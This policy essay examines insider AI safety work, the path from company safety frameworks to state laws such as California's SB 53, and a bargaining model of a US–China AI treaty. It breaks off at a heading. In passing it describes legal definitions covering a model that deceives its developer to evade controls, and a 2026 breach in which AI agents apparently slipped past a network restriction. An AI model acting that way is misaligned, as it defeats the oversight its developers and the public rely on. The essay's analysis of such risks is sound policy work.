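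A critic who works closely with the French AI safety community doubted that CeSIA deserved much credit for the achievements listed in Charbel-Raphael's essay. He thought that credit in this field is very hard to measure and that many of the outcomes would probably have occurred without CeSIA. In response, Charbel-Raphael edited the essay to make clear that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of those decisions. But he kept four specific claims that he said people could check, or soon would be able to: the Hiroshima questions, a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines, a video by a popular French news presenter and an opinion poll.

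Drafts of the questionnaire could show whether the wording came from CeSIA, which is better evidence than most insiders can offer, but not whether another adviser would have proposed the same questions a month later. Someone might have, since whistleblower protection was already a common topic in AI policy. The questions also have a limited effect on companies, because a company can answer a question about whistleblowers without protecting them.

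### What animal welfare campaigners can count

Animal welfare groups have used a similar mix of threats and help for longer and have tracked the results. In *Corporate campaigns work* (2023), Jamie Harris urged AI campaigners to copy their methods. He thought corporate campaigns needed a range of roles and tactics, and he saw a gap between GovAI, a research institute that writes policy proposals, and PauseAI, which protests. Few AI groups in 2023 negotiated with companies while remaining ready to protest.

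Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* describes such a negotiation with Carrefour, the French supermarket chain. A representative of the alliance, which is a coalition of animal groups, asked Carrefour to switch to cage-free eggs. If it refused, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its headquarters and shops, and advertisements would shame it. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that campaigners had also spent a decade getting to know decision-makers at large food companies and finding supporters of reform inside each. When McDonald's put its British chief executive in charge of its global operations, British advocates who had already won reforms in the UK approached him, and the company later made a major pledge.

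After a company pledged to go cage-free, its staff still had to change what it bought. Someone who works with food companies on cage-free eggs writes in a discussion of *Cage-free in the US* that hardly anyone at these companies is indifferent to animals, but that they have trouble working out how to act on their concern. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* counts help with implementation as part of corporate outreach, alongside the campaigns.

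According to a May 2024 Open Wing Alliance count listed in *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*, companies had fulfilled 89% of the cage-free pledges due by 2023. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms, so the figure relies on companies' own claims. It also leaves out the large group of pledges due in 2025, many of which major food companies were failing to meet.

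Even a perfect count of kept pledges would not show how much the campaigns achieved. If 100 companies make a pledge and 89 keep it, but 40 of those would have changed suppliers anyway, the campaign accounts for only 49. Open Philanthropy is confident that the American pledges would not have happened without advocates, but its history of the pledges does not give the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* addresses the problem more carefully by tracking laws and bird flu outbreaks in 44 countries along with the pledges, since laws and outbreaks can also change how farmers keep hens.

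AI companies' promises are harder to check by counting than pledges to buy cage-free eggs. They are more like the Better Chicken Commitment, a standard for chickens raised for meat that has five requirements, including third-party checks. "Employee-like access" could also be split into requirements, covering staff, internal messages, training records, publication and time. If a campaign had published such a list before the companies announced their terms, it would have been harder for OpenAI to claim that it was keeping its promise.

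### Why stay in the room

The evidence that insider work amounts to safetywashing is mixed. OpenAI gained good publicity from a programme that gives evaluators much less than Altman had promised, and Google got credit for its weapons pledge for years before dropping it. But METR's access to Anthropic produced a conclusion that the company's critics could use against it, which would be unlikely if the access were only for publicity.

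An adviser who depends on being invited back may stop saying unwelcome things. Charbel-Raphael admits that an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a sycophant. His critic added that mistakes in private advice go uncorrected, because nobody outside sees the bad memo that made an official stop listening. Shlegeris sees a benefit in contact with companies. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argues that people who push for radical change are often sloppy and out of touch with reality, though he does not think this shows that the moderates are right. A reader replied that friendship also affects judgement, because it is hard to believe that people you like are doing harm. Both effects are plausible, and the same person may well experience both.

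Staff who leave are the most awkward evidence for the argument about the ten employees, because they have tried what it proposes. One reader of Shlegeris's essay counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former employee in the discussion said he had left because he distrusted the leadership, not because of particular safety policies. He thought many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly for show. Shlegeris replied that most of the people he had spoken to left because the work was unpleasant and they thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people to stay if the company has very few safety staff.

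Someone had to take part in each of these decisions, but a particular person's presence is justified only if the decision would have been worse without them. Google's employees in 2018 pass that test most clearly. The people who negotiated Apollo's right to disclose a refusal probably pass it too, since OpenAI had little reason to volunteer such a clause. CeSIA may have passed it on two questions in a questionnaire. Shlegeris similarly thinks one more safety-minded engineer at Anthropic adds little to the company's safeguards, because many colleagues would do the same work. He says working there might still make sense, especially for someone doing safety research that other companies could use.

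## How safety methods developed in companies become legal requirements

One company's safeguard does not restrain a competitor that ignores it. People who defend technical work and work inside AI companies reply that the law can make the competitor adopt it. In their account, a company first shows that a practice is feasible by doing it, for example by testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and publishing the results. Legislators then copy the practice into a bill, because they need something concrete to require and few of them have staff who have evaluated an AI model. Once the bill passes, every company above a certain size has to follow the practice, including those that would never have done so voluntarily.

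When one company already runs a safety test every few months, its competitors can hardly tell a legislative committee that the test is impossible. That company also has a reason to support a bill requiring the test, because it already bears a cost that its competitors don't.

If this account is right, it answers the argument that safety research slows careful labs and leaves a careless one in front, because a law would impose the same delay on both. Research and legislation would also clearly complement each other. Research would work out how to do what the law requires, and the law would extend those methods to companies that would not adopt them voluntarily.

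### From the first frameworks to California's law

In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven companies promised to test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models could do. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) then founded the Frontier Model Forum to work out best practices and share information with lawmakers, according to the law firm Akin's summary from that time, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level.

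At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned this into an industry norm. Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind, to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that point. Nobody could punish a company for breaking these promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS, suggests that the commitments were so light because officials negotiated them with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

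The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives few details. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides them. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send regulators a report on each model and notify them of serious incidents. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

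California turned voluntary commitments by AI developers into law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

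Three clauses closely resemble what companies were already doing.

| Clause of SB 53 | Practice it resembles | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | The levels in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework | Where each threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it |
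| The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks | Tests of models by METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute | Whether to use outsiders, which ones, and how much they may see |
| The developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results | System cards, such as the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 | Which tests to run and how much detail to give |

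The last clause follows practice so closely that a developer satisfies it by putting the required information in its system card.

### What SB 53 adds and what it leaves to the company

California's law requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework and, most importantly, to comply with it. Breaking a voluntary policy had only embarrassed a company. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about compliance. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that shaped the law. Google broke at most a promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety document in early 2025, but doing the same today with a model large enough for the law to cover would be illegal.

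A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models that only its own staff use. The Seoul commitments did not include regular reports to regulators on these internal models.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Few incidents qualify. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control, if either leads to death or injury, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's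 office calls the deception rule a world first.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face illustrates how high this bar is. It killed and injured nobody, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that agents which slip past a network restriction have not deceived anyone. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public might have learned nothing from it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish an annual summary without names. Campaigners who hope to use incidents to build support will still depend on companies, journalists and employees to tell them what happened.

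The law bars companies from punishing some of those employees for warning the authorities about catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such warnings. These rules correct company practice instead of adopting it. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) traces the demand for protection to May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while working on a product may not be protected.

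SB 53 barely specifies how safe a model has to be. A developer must describe its thresholds, but legislators set no maximum level of risk and required no particular safeguard. As Singer and Phillips-Robins summarise it, the law doesn't specify what standards go into the framework but makes the company follow whatever it has written. A company could lawfully adopt a lax framework and comply with it. It could also weaken a strict one, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

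### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have since enacted similar laws. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers. The original bill required outside audits, but fierce opposition forced its sponsors to drop them.

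Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law borrows many of its main duties from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires companies to give employees who report a concern monthly updates on its status, and to send summaries to their directors every quarter.

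The auditors must know frontier models well and have no financial conflicts of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they assess the company's compliance and internal controls, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report. The ban on financial conflicts would not stop a company from hiring auditors who are friends with its staff, which was one of Gyges's objections to METR's work at Anthropic. There may also be few qualified auditors, because people who understand these models well enough to check them have mostly worked at or with the labs.

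The audits have the same gap as California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits check whether companies meet their own standards. An auditor can therefore report that a company ran every test it promised, but cannot say that it promised too few.

These laws complicate the idea that company practice comes before legal requirements, because lawmakers were ahead of most of the industry on audits. Legislators in New York and California tried to require audits in 2025, and Illinois did require them two months before Amodei offered evaluators "employee-like" access and Altman matched his offer. By then, outside testing of models was already common, but regular checks on whether companies followed their own rules were not.

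### Did company practice cause the law?

The resemblance between the documents is good evidence about why SB 53 has the provisions it does, but much weaker evidence about why California passed such a law at all. Legislators in all fifty states could read the same frameworks, but by July 2026 only three states had turned them into law. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending, and Congress had not passed such a law. Company practice can explain why the three laws are similar, but not why these particular states passed them.

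Newsom vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required third-party audits and a way to shut a model down completely, made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and imposed duties on cloud computing companies. Newsom objected that it would apply a blanket restriction and did not fit the pace of the technology. CSIS concludes from this and similar cases that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest bills that mirror industry practice became law.

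But both SB 1047 and SB 53 required a safety framework, the element copied from companies. SB 53 became law after Wiener left out most requirements that companies were not already meeting. This suggests that company practice limited what the governor would accept, rather than producing the law by example. That limit also depended heavily on Newsom. Majorities in both houses had voted for SB 1047, and if he had signed it, California would have had a law that went well beyond industry practice.

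The fate of individual measures gives a slightly fuller test.

| Measure | Company practice before 2025 | What happened in the states |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Common among the largest developers | Required in all three |
| Report with each new model | Common, with lapses | Required in California and Illinois |
| Incident reports to government | No regular practice | Required in California and New York |
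| Whistleblower protection | Poor, and at OpenAI the reverse | Required in California and Illinois |
| Regular outside audit of compliance | Rare | Dropped in California and New York, required in Illinois |
| Full shutdown of a model | No comparable practice | Only in the vetoed SB 1047 |

Measures that companies already practised became law, but so did incident and whistleblower rules, which they had not practised. Legislators could copy these two from other industries, such as aviation and finance, where they have long histories. They also place little burden on companies, which resisted liability and shutdown requirements far more than paperwork. The burden of a measure may predict whether it becomes law better than prior practice does, but the two are hard to separate because companies tend to adopt the less burdensome measures voluntarily.

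Lobbying clearly played a part in this. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the trade group Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53, saying it would duplicate other reporting and stifle innovation, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. This counts against the claim that companies welcome a law that formalises what they already do, because three of the four companies on Wiener's list opposed it. They may have disliked the penalties, or feared that a mild law would lead to a stricter one. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

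Public opinion is unlikely to explain why Newsom rejected one bill and signed the other. Tran cites a survey in which more people worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. That concern may be why Newsom wanted to sign something, but it cannot explain his different decisions unless Californians changed their minds within a year.

Outsiders, by contrast, did affect the outcome. Three advocacy groups (Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project) sponsored SB 53. The defeated bill, SB 1047, also helped. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which he probably would not have done without the bill, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report they published in June 2025. Some of SB 1047's critics, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced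 and realistic. This resembles the contrast effect, in which a stricter demand makes a milder one look better, but with bills in place of protest groups. Casado and Ball may also just have preferred a bill without liability.

Governments also shaped the practices that legislators later copied. The White House requested the promises of July 2023, and ministers organised the Seoul commitments. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold first used in President Biden's 2023 executive order. CSIS calls the process a complex coevolution between governments and companies. Legislators also did not simply adopt the transparency framework that Anthropic published in mid-2025 as a recommendation for lawmakers. SB 53 includes a requirement to protect model weights from theft, which the framework lacked.

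Company practice probably made SB 53 easier to write and harder to attack, and it influenced which parts stayed in the bill. Passing the law also took legislators and advocates, who pushed it through while most of the companies whose practices they had copied tried to stop them.

### Does copying freeze a low standard?

A law that copies current practice also copies its weaknesses, and may make them seem acceptable and remove the pressure to fix them. Legislators have sometimes instead passed technology-forcing rules, which require results that no available method yet achieves.

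The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. No manufacturer had a car in production that could meet these limits. The industry said the deadlines were impossible, and it was partly right. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a year's delay in 1973, and Congress later allowed further delays. Cars met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits about five years late, and did not achieve the full 90% cut in nitrogen oxides until the 1990s. But most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car.

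The idea of a catalytic converter for cars existed before the rule, but a working product did not. The engineer Eugene Houdry had developed a converter in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Until 1970, neither carmakers nor oil companies had much reason to solve that problem.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, only partly fits the common account that industry found substitutes and governments could then easily ban the old products. The account is accurate for spray cans, because cheap alternatives existed when the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but it is a poor description of refrigerators and industrial solvents. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation came to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market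 in about five years if there was enough demand.

The treaty then committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out. Chemists knew of promising substitutes for these uses before there was a rule, but companies developed them for sale only afterward. Their progress made a stricter rule possible. The car and CFC cases are therefore more alike than people usually suggest. In both, legislators demanded more than any company was doing, but no more than some engineers already thought possible.

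This gives some idea of which AI rules could require more than companies already do. Engineers know how to start on protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, keeping agents inside a test environment and letting auditors read training records, but companies do less of these than they could because they are expensive or slow. A rule with a deadline might work for them much as it did for exhaust fumes. Nobody has a comparable starting point for proving that an AI system far more capable than people will do what people intend. A law that demanded such proof would in effect be a pause until someone invented a method, and its supporters should defend it as one.

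The other difficulty is measurement. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust and compare the reading with a legal limit, but the risk that a model will escape its developer's control has no agreed unit, and an inspector who asked for it would get the developer's own estimate. Legislators can more easily write technology-forcing rules for the testable parts of the problem, such as whether a hired team of hackers can steal the model's weights.

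The evidence that copying freezes a standard is mixed so far. State law has become stricter since SB 53, as Illinois's audit requirement shows. But California's process for updating its own law is more limited than the feedback loop Tran describes. The state's technology department recommends changes every year, but only to three definitions that determine how large a model or company must be for the law to apply. The department can propose covering more companies, but it isn't required to consider whether those companies should do more. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, expert panels reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and governments used their reports to tighten the required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

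The duty to comply may even lead companies to weaken their frameworks. Before SB 53, a company could win praise for an ambitious promise and break it with little consequence. Now a broken promise may bring a fine and a lawsuit, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for the smallest company that the heavier duties cover, and a lawsuit by the state would probably worry executives more. Researchers could test whether frameworks have weakened by counting how many firm commitments from before January 2026, when the law took effect, became vague in later versions. Companies also change their frameworks for other reasons, so the count would be more convincing if it included developers the law doesn't cover.

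Congress could freeze the standard more firmly than any state. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that overrides state AI laws. In June 2026, OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that many of the building blocks already exist and cites the industry's voluntary commitments to the White House. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the plan "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into national law. OpenAI had lobbied against one of those laws nine months earlier. A federal version would have the advantage of binding developers wherever they work. But if it also stopped states from going further, no state could build on another's law, as Illinois did with California's, and any improvement would have to get through Congress.

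### When voluntary steps forestall a law

Companies may also adopt a practice to prevent a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) mathematically models a company, a group of activists who can boycott it and, in one version, a government regulator. Without the regulator, the option to regulate itself hurts the company and helps the activists, who can use a boycott to force a concession. With a regulator, the option helps the company and hurts the activists. The company regulates itself to head off public rules, and the activists continue the boycott because they want those rules. On this reasoning, campaigners who stop when a lab makes a voluntary promise may be giving up the chance of public rules, which would be worth more to them.

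Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies could prevent stricter government regulation by joining voluntary environmental programmes. In experiments on voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Activists and officials responded in the same way as voters, although they might be expected to be harder to satisfy because they follow the subject closely.

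Another pair of studies seems to contradict this. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) examined practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. It found that news of a change in corporate practice can increase public support for laws requiring that change, though the effect depended on people's politics.

The two results may differ because people were judging different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that mandate the practice companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that go well beyond it. A voluntary step could therefore help a law that copies it and hurt a stricter one, which is roughly what happened to SB 53 and SB 1047, respectively. This explanation is suggestive at best, because neither set of experiments concerned AI and lobbying explains the Californian result at least as well.

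If both effects are real, whether the voluntary step was a good idea depends on how much better a strict law would have been than a modest one. Suppose, for illustration, that without the step there is a 20% chance of a strict law and a 20% chance of a modest one, and that with it the chances are 10% and 60%. Because the step adds 40 points to the chance of a modest law and takes 10 from the chance of a strict one, it is worthwhile unless the strict law is more than four times as valuable. Someone who thinks that published frameworks achieve little, and that only binding limits could prevent a catastrophe, may well believe the strict law is that much more valuable.

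The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the most important current case. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: companies monitor their models during training and use, a team inside each company checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside party checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

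The Accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but adds that the text leaves room for some provisions to become law later. The Accord could therefore be a step towards legislation or a replacement for it.

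Several of the Accord's features match the conditions under which Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect. Its steps are modest, and most of the leading American developers have joined. A senator who would rather not vote on AI can now say that the companies have already accepted audits. But the Accord's auditors report to the company's own board, while Illinois requires a published report that also goes to the attorney general. If Congress wrote the Accord into law and overrode the states, a national audit requirement would replace the only one whose results the public can read.

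The Accord may not have displaced any binding rules, though, because the administration had shown little interest in them. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe". The June order instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access to their models. By then, five developers had agreements with the government's testing centre. Their cooperation may have forestalled a law by making a compulsory scheme look unnecessary, or officials who disliked regulation may have chosen the voluntary version whatever the companies did.

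A fairer test will come when a bill with real limits reaches a vote. If opponents cite the Accord to argue against the bill, and legislators who once favoured the bill repeat the argument, the Accord will have done what Egorov and Harstad's company intended. If the bill's sponsors cite the Accord to show that audits are feasible, it will have worked more like the frameworks of 2023.

### Why a company might want a law to bind it

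Anthropic gave the best-known reply to both objections when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that labs with increasingly powerful models may face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a law removes this incentive by making disclosure compulsory for everyone. On this view, even a law that only copies current practice is useful, because companies might otherwise weaken that practice.

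There is good evidence that companies are tempted to relax their safeguards when competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's weaker 2026 policy also refers to what competitors do. Both companies have therefore said in writing that their safeguards depend partly on their rivals', which is the problem a common rule is supposed to fix.

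SB 53 requires a company to have a safety framework and explain any changes to it, but not to keep any particular safeguard. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It probably does make it harder for a company to stop publishing altogether or to abandon a promise quietly. That matters most for the developers that disclosed least, such as xAI, which Tran says drew criticism for opaque safety testing.

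Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports a stronger law than the one it endorsed. If competition weakens safeguards, the law has to set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves and require someone outside the company to check that it is met. Amodei's June 2026 call for binding regulation came close to this.

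## How a lead in AI could make a treaty easier or harder to reach

A law passed in Sacramento or Washington does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. People who want every frontier developer to slow down therefore need governments to agree, above all those of the United States and China. The fourth claim is that the country ahead in AI is best placed to get such an agreement. Critics reply that competing for that lead is the race the treaty should stop.

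### What the defenders propose

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), on the competition with China, describes two futures. In the first, which Anthropic prefers, Washington closes the loopholes in its controls on chip exports, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, China stays only a few months behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and it thinks their prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the first future, the United States also gains leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so tighter controls would also be good for its business.

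In his June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. The coalition would grow by making membership "more and more attractive" and staying outside less so. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it does not, he thinks the coalition could still "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression.

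The most detailed plan for negotiating is McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council. He wants talks limited to safety, alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He believes no effective agreement is possible while China expects to catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

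These writers move between three benefits of being ahead, and each works differently.

A lead in AI may give a country something to trade in treaty talks, such as a slowdown or access to chips, but only if the country is willing to give it up. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so under his plan the United States could offer only some restraint on its models. Amodei's coalition would offer chips, but only to countries that reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably see that condition as a demand to give up power at home.

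A lead may also give the leader time for safety work. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This benefit does not require a treaty, but using the lead for safety work leaves less of it for negotiations. If American labs stop for six months to do safety work, their lead will be six months shorter when negotiations begin. A national lead also does little to reduce competition among American companies, whose own safety policies already make allowances for what rivals do.

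A lead in AI may let one side set the terms of a treaty. Anthropic says democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Seeking advantage is a familiar reason for negotiating over weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists it as one of three major purposes, with disarmament and stability, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once. But the other side may not sign a treaty that keeps it behind.

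### A bargaining model of the race

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states fight when both know that war is costly and could avoid the expense by agreeing on the likely result. In his example, two sides can divide $100, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Those splits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement.

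The same arithmetic applies to a race to build advanced AI. Let the prize be 1, meaning all the wealth and influence that winning would bring. Let x be the share a treaty gives the leader, for instance through an allowance of computing power or votes in a governing body. Without a treaty, the leader wins the race with probability p, and racing costs the leader c1 and the follower c2.

Racing is then worth p − c1 to the leader and 1 − p − c2 to the follower. If a treaty gives the leader a share x, the follower gets 1 − x. The leader accepts any x above p − c1, and the follower accepts any x below p + c2. Both therefore accept any x between these two values, a range of width c1 + c2.

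| Case | Leader's chance of winning | Cost of racing to each side | Range of leader's shares | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest lead | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bigger lead | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Overwhelming lead | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.15 |
| Modest lead, costlier race | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the model, a bigger lead gets the leader better terms but does not widen the range of treaties both sides would accept. This supports the idea that a lead lets one side set the terms, but not that a lead by itself makes a treaty more likely. An overwhelming lead narrows the range, because no treaty can give the leader more than the whole prize. The range widens when racing becomes more harmful or expensive.

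Fearon measures what each side would lose by fighting relative to the stakes. If winning is worth far more, the same losses matter less, and the range of deals both sides would prefer to fighting shrinks. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An official who believes that has a reason to race despite almost any ordinary loss, so believing the usual argument for a lead also makes a compromise harder.

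Unlike the other costs of racing, the expected loss from a catastrophe that destroys the prize grows with the stakes. Suppose racing carries a chance q that AI escapes everyone's control and neither side gets anything. Racing is then worth (1 − q)p − c1 to the leader and (1 − q)(1 − p) − c2 to the follower, and the range has width c1 + c2 + q. With p = 0.6, costs of 0.1 each and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the range runs from 0.44 to 0.74. It would be wider still if both sides thought extinction worse than losing a race, as most people would.

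The value of q affects the range only through what the two governments believe about it. If only the leader believes in the 10% risk, the range widens from 0.2 to 0.26. If only the follower does, it widens to 0.24. The leader's belief has a slightly larger effect because the leader has more to lose.

### Cheating and exposed secrets

Treaties also bring losses, since the other side may cheat and inspectors may learn secrets. Suppose the leader expects to lose 0.15 in these ways and the follower 0.10. With p = 0.6 and a loss of 0.1 each from racing, the leader needs a share above 0.65, but the follower will not let it have more than 0.60. No deal is possible because their combined loss from the treaty, 0.25, is larger than the 0.2 they would save by not racing. If each side would lose 0.2 from racing instead, the leader accepts any share above 0.55 and the follower lets it have anything below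 0.70, so a deal is possible again.

Fearon gets a similar result for surprise attacks. Suppose the leader has a 0.75 chance of winning if it breaks a treaty first and a 0.5 chance if the follower does. The 0.25 difference is larger than the joint cost of racing, 0.2, so at least one side always has a reason to break the deal, even though both would be better off if both kept it. A threat to retaliate in the next round doesn't help if the loser may not get a next round. Fearon doubts that such advantages often eliminate the range of acceptable deals. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

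The size of these losses depends on what inspections reveal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the $2.7 trillion that the world spent on its militaries in 2016, much of which rivals could save by agreeing to limits. Fear of secret cheating alone does not explain why they rarely do, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal requires monitoring that detects cheating reliably enough to deter it, but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

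By these standards, a treaty limiting AI looks hard to reach. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble with technologies that have civilian uses, and they give cyber weapons as an example of something harder to limit than warships. They also expect more trouble when cheating brings a quick advantage, and Anthropic writes that a regime could deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks.

Some parts of AI development should be easier to monitor than others. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing fissile material, which takes a few large plants, with turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. Training a frontier model is more like producing fissile material, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, while improving the algorithms is more like making the weapons.

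An American lead in AI would probably make a treaty easier to verify in one way and harder in another. McGuire expects superior American models to make Chinese cheating easier to detect and punish, which would reduce the need for inspectors in China. But a stronger rival can do more damage with what its inspectors see, so China would have more reason to keep them out. China would also need to check the United States, which could break out of the treaty fastest and has the most valuable secrets. A larger American lead would require more intrusive inspections of American labs.

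### If the lead is about to change

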